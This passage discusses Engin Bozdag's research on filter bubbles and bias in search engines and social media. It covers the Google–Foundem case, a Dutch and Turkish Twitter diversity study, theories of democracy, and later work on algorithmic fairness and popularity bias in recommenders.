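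The dispute over Google's treatment of Foundem and similar services led the European Commission to fine Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for giving its own comparison-shopping service an illegal advantage in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The ruling is much firmer support for Bozdag's point about companies favouring their own products than the complaints from rivals available in 2013. However, it concerns how Google designed its results, not an operator's judgment about one site. Google's 2011 admissions about manual penalties and exception lists are still better evidence of such judgments than any of the audits.

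### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The audits and experiments show that selection and ranking measurably change what people see. Their results differ on whether personalization narrows it, and much of the difference comes from what each study used for comparison. WeChat's software offered fewer new topics than friends did, but friends also filter what a user sees. X's software showed Democrats more conservative posts than a chronological feed did, but those users had chosen whom to follow, so the chronological feed was already one-sided. A personalized feed can therefore be more varied than the alternative and still be narrow. The studies of Google search and YouTube that Gauthier and colleagues cite also found little evidence of filter bubbles. The main evidence of narrowing here comes from Meta's ranking, but the Meta experiment detected no effect on attitudes.

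Bozdag's claim about human operators doesn't depend on how that dispute turns out. When Google removed Trouw from its index, the newspaper disappeared for everyone, whatever their politics or search history. Such an intervention can be unfair to a publisher and leave all readers with the same poorer results without creating a filter bubble. Software could also isolate every user from opposing views without employees handling individual posts. The finding that X showed Democrats more conservative content therefore counts against Pariser's prediction, but not against the claim that people at these companies intervene.

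## What later scholars took from the paper

Bozdag hoped the model would make ethical arguments about filtering more concrete, and he applied it to one value, user autonomy. If information is a primary good, software that affects what people find also affects how far they can govern themselves. This might suggest that users should control the software as fully as possible, and so services should rely on explicit personalization.

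Bozdag rejected that conclusion, partly because people describe their own interests badly. Following a 1997 article by Friedman and Nissenbaum, he also argued that too much control can get in the way of people's goals. For example, having to adjust forty settings before searching for a dentist would delay the search. He thought the amount of control mattered less than which parts of the algorithm users can control and how well they understand it. He proposed a search engine that guesses what the user wants, tells them that it has personalized the results and why, and asks simple questions to check its assumptions. In his view, letting users turn personalization off would not be enough, because nobody can cope with so much unfiltered information.

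Bozdag and Timmermans had put more emphasis on user control in an earlier paper, *Values in the filter bubble*. They concluded that autonomy requires more of it, and wanted users to be able to customize the filter. They already thought that explaining a filter's effects would help people more than publishing its code. In one of their examples, someone searches for "Ajax", meaning the Greek hero, gets the Amsterdam football club, and sees the mistake at once. But if Google wrongly assumes that someone looking for the best digital camera cares mostly about price, a user who knows little about cameras may never notice. An explanation is therefore most useful to people who know least about what they are searching for.

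The 2013 argument has a gap because Bozdag describes autonomy as making one's own decisions, "even if those decisions are sometimes wrong". By that standard, a person who misdescribes their interests on a form and gets a dull news feed has still decided for themselves. Their mistake shows that explicit personalization can be inaccurate, but it doesn't show a loss of autonomy. The argument is stronger if the form misled them, as it may have misled the people in Lavie's study who took "politics" to mean local politics. The proposed dialogue also relies on what users say about themselves. People probably find it easier to correct a specific guess than to describe their interests from scratch, but Bozdag gave no evidence for this.

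Telling people about a filter may not change what they read. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (2026) sorts social media users into three profiles. The largest is made up of younger people who know a good deal about algorithms but still show strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. This doesn't refute Bozdag's proposal, because knowing about algorithms in general is different from seeing a notice on a particular search result. Telling people may still be worthwhile even if they go on reading the same things, since they can hardly object to a filter they don't know about.

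For the design work, Bozdag recommended value sensitive design, a method that combines philosophical analysis of the values at stake with research on users and on the technology. Designers are supposed to anticipate the different settings in which people will use a system. For example, Facebook users could sort friends into lists and share different things with each, but Spotify ignored the lists and showed all of a user's friends what the user played. The method is less helpful when values conflict. In the thesis, Bozdag reports critics' complaint that it does not settle whose values count, and mentions two researchers who failed to persuade engineers and managers to build privacy into a product.

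### The thesis and its Twitter study

By 2015, Bozdağ attributed filter bubbles to algorithms, human operators and users' selective exposure, meaning their preference for information they agree with. This definition is much wider than Pariser's. It covers the filters that Sunstein's readers choose for themselves, and arguably even Google's removal of Trouw. It is convenient for studying everything that narrows people's information, but it makes filter bubbles easier to find, and finding one no longer implies that personalization caused it.

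The thesis includes a study of how users themselves contribute to this on Twitter, which did not yet personalize timelines. Starting in January 2013, Bozdağ and his co-authors collected tweets for over a month from influential Dutch and Turkish accounts belonging to news media, journalists, bloggers and politicians. They sorted these accounts by political leaning into five Dutch and nine Turkish groups, then added ordinary users who followed such accounts and had retweeted at least five of their posts. After removing spammers, they had 1,981 Dutch and 1,746 Turkish users.

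To measure how varied each user's political information was, they used normalized entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log n

Here pᵢ is the share of the tweets a user received that came from group i, and n is the number of groups. A user who receives tweets from only one group scores 0, and one who receives equal shares from all of them scores 1. Two other measures covered minorities, which the researchers defined as accounts linked to parties with few or no seats in parliament, and members of parliament from ethnic minorities in larger parties. In both countries, these accounts wrote about 15% of the tweets from influential accounts.

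| Average user | Netherlands | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of tweets received, including retweets | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Diversity of tweets the user retweeted | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Share of all minority tweets that the user received | 15% | 2% |
| Minority share of the tweets received from influential accounts | 23% | 2% |

Bozdağ saw no bubble in either country on the first measure, entropy. But comparing the countries is not straightforward, because the number of groups affects the score. A user who gets half their tweets from each of two groups scores 0.43 if there are five groups but only 0.32 if there are nine, so countries with similar averages can have different feeds. Entropy also falls only slightly when a minority group is missing from a feed. Someone who hears equally from four of five groups and never from the fifth still scores 0.86.

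That is a good reason to count minority tweets separately, and the two countries differ widely when they are counted this way. The Turkish minority accounts wrote about 15% of the tweets but supplied only 2% of what the average user received, while the Dutch ones supplied more than their share. In the Turkish sample, 57% of users received less than 5% of all minority tweets. For the Dutch sample, the thesis gives two conflicting figures, 14% and 23%, one in the text and the other in the table.

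Some of the difference may come from the choice of accounts. The Dutch list includes GroenLinks and ChristenUnie, both established parties, while the Turkish list includes politicians from the Kurdish party BDP and small newspapers such as Evrensel. Bozdağ's conclusion that minorities could not reach much of the Turkish sample is also slightly too strong, since a user who received 4% of minority tweets did hear from minorities. Because no algorithm ordered the timeline, the most likely cause of the limited reach is whom people chose to follow. The data can't show whether they avoided minority accounts or had never come across them.

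### What a filter does to democracy

*Breaking the filter bubble* (Bozdag and van den Hoven, 2016) argues that different theories of democracy object to different harms from narrowed information. Suppose a city plans to demolish a poor neighbourhood and many residents get their news from a personalized feed. A liberal would object that the software made choices for the residents without their knowledge. A deliberative democrat, who thinks citizens should settle public questions by exchanging reasons, would object that supporters and opponents of the plan never hear each other's arguments.

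Two other theories are less familiar. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's contestatory democracy, citizens must be able to challenge what the government does, so the worst outcome is that residents hear of the plan too late or can't make their protest known. Agonists such as Chantal Mouffe see lasting conflict as normal in politics and distrust appeals to consensus. They and Iris Marion Young, who wanted special measures to include disadvantaged groups, would worry that the tenants' objections never reach the majority.

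These complaints call for different remedies. In the first half of 2014, Bozdag and van den Hoven looked for tools meant to combat filter bubbles and found 15, all of which fitted the liberal or the deliberative theory. One tool showed users their filter bubbles and let them change the filter, but users who liked their bubble could stay in it, which a liberal might accept but a deliberative democrat would not.

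Getting people to read opposing views is also difficult. The 2013 paper cited an experiment by Munson and Resnick in which people who disliked challenging items kept ignoring them, even when the researchers highlighted the agreeable items or put them first. The 2016 article adds a study of the search engine Bing. Mixing left-leaning and right-leaning sources in political search results did not increase clicks on the other side's outlets. But when the researchers chose opposing pages whose language resembled the user's own, reading shifted 25% towards the centre.

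Bozdag and van den Hoven wanted online services to experiment with the neglected theories too, for example by helping marginalized groups reach a larger audience. They quote a Facebook manager who thought that deciding to promote particular information was a "very slippery slope". This is a weak argument for leaving rankings alone, since any ranking promotes something. But the proposal requires somebody to decide which groups deserve the help, and that would probably be a service's designers and operators, whose judgments Bozdag had wanted others to examine. Reaching an audience also may not be enough. In Tamara Witschge's study of Dutch online forums, participants tried to shut out dissenting voices instead of answering them.

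The argument also affects how to interpret the experiments on live platforms. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts, which is good by a deliberative standard. But we can learn little from this finding about whether small parties or ethnic minorities reached anyone.

### From search engines to AI in general

Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues reviewed the literature on the ethics of algorithms in 2016 and sorted its concerns into six types, such as inconclusive evidence and unfair outcomes. They cite Bozdag to dispute the belief that automating decisions removes bias, and again on the tension between giving users control and keeping their information diverse. They take their three categories for the origins of bias directly from older work by Friedman and Nissenbaum.

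The support is sound as a reply to the claim that automation removes human bias, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. But Mittelstadt and colleagues also hold that algorithms inevitably make biased decisions, which no number of cases about Google and Facebook could establish. They reason that any design reflects its designer's values, at least in the sense that somebody preferred it to the alternatives. This is a looser sense of "bias" than systematic and unfair discrimination. Their explanation also covers only the values that programmers build into code, so it leaves out the operators who intervene later, whom Bozdag emphasized.

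The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* later repeated the passage almost word for word, with "AI systems" in place of algorithms. The page almost certainly took it from the 2016 review, since it adapts that review's map of concerns and names Mittelstadt and colleagues. Bozdag had made the point about search engines and social networks, but the page applies it to AI in general and does not name him, so its readers would have no reason to connect it with him. *The Ethics of Algorithms*, by Aggarwal, Cowls and colleagues (2020), also built on the 2016 review.

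Evaggelia Pitoura and colleagues (2017), who cite the paper, proposed formal measures of bias in online information, which Bozdag had described but not measured. They distinguish content that differs between users because of a protected attribute, such as gender, from content that is skewed for everyone who receives it. Most of Bozdag's examples are closer to the second kind; a page missing from Google's index, for example, is missing for everyone.

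Nicola Perra and Luis Rocha (2019) simulated a network in which people adopt opinions according to what a filter shows them. The filter picked opinions at random, by time, or by the user's current beliefs, and picking by current beliefs affected the outcome most. Perra and Rocha also tried pushing one opinion to all users, roughly as an operator could do by hand, and found that even a slight push could change which opinion prevailed. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people change their minds, but they suggest why Bozdag's operators might matter even if they rarely intervene.

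*Public Service Algorithm* (2025) is closer to Bozdag's interest in design. It describes a system in which language models rate news articles by criteria drawn from the values of public broadcasters, including diversity and depth of analysis, and compares their ratings with those of experienced editors. Such a system makes its values explicit, which Bozdag would presumably have welcomed, although choosing the criteria is still a form of gatekeeping.

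### Comparison with fairness research

Research on algorithmic fairness usually starts with decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and compares the outcomes for different groups. A researcher might check whether a lending program rejects a larger share of the women who would have repaid than of the men who would have. According to the Council of Europe page, a decision can be discriminatory solely because of its effect on a protected class, even if the evidence behind it is sound. Bozdag, by contrast, was concerned with who gets seen and heard. The injured party in his examples is often a newspaper or a protest movement, along with readers who don't know what they have missed.

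The two concerns overlap more than their vocabulary suggests. Daniil and Hollink, who study book recommendation at CWI, a Dutch research institute, note that where computer scientists talk of "bias", library scholars may say "marginalization" or "erasure". The minority figures in the Twitter study measure unequal outcomes, since they compare what minority accounts wrote with what users received. Most of the cases in the 2013 paper lack such a comparison. Fairness measures also miss some cases, because somebody has to choose which groups to compare. A test for discrimination by race or gender would not have helped Foundem, the price-comparison site that Google demoted.

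A fair result is also harder to define. A borrower who would have repaid has a fairly strong claim to a loan, but nobody is entitled to a particular number of readers. Bozdağ takes two possible standards from the media scholars Denis McQuail and Jan van Cuilenburg. Under reflection, the media should represent the differences in society in proportion, and under openness, they should give all people and ideas equal access. A party with 2% of the vote would deserve about 2% of the attention under reflection and as much as the governing party under openness. Bozdağ leans towards openness, arguing that social change usually begins with minority views. That is a reasonable argument for giving small groups more than their proportional share, but it doesn't establish how much more.

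### Bias in the method itself

In *Algorithms are not neutral*, Stinson (2021) criticizes discussions that treat algorithmic bias as coming only from biased data or biased people, which gives the impression that clean data and good intentions could eliminate it. Stinson uses collaborative filtering as a counterexample.

Suppose that everyone rates films honestly, and that 5,000 people have rated one good film but only five have rated another that is just as good. The software finds recommendations through users who have already rated a film, so it will suggest the first one to far more people. Some of them will watch and rate it, which will make the software suggest it even more, though nobody meant to harm the second film. Stinson also describes a homogenizing bias, which draws users towards the same items. Stinson argues that these statistical effects can lead to discrimination, because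 people with unusual data are often already marginalized in society. If so, the effects can also be biases in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

Bozdag's account already allows for part of this. He counted popularity as a technical bias, which requires no ill will from anyone. But he treated popularity mainly as something designers feed into a ranking, such as votes or "likes". Stinson argues that popularity bias can arise from the way the method learns, even if no designer chose to reward popularity. This adds to Bozdag's model, because an engineer who used the model only to look for questionable ranking factors could miss this source of bias.

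People's choices still matter. Daniil and Hollink tested how several kinds of collaborative filtering pass on popularity bias, and warn that estimates of bias depend on design and implementation details that researchers often overlook. A team with clean data and good intentions could therefore make its recommender more or less biased without realizing it had made a choice.
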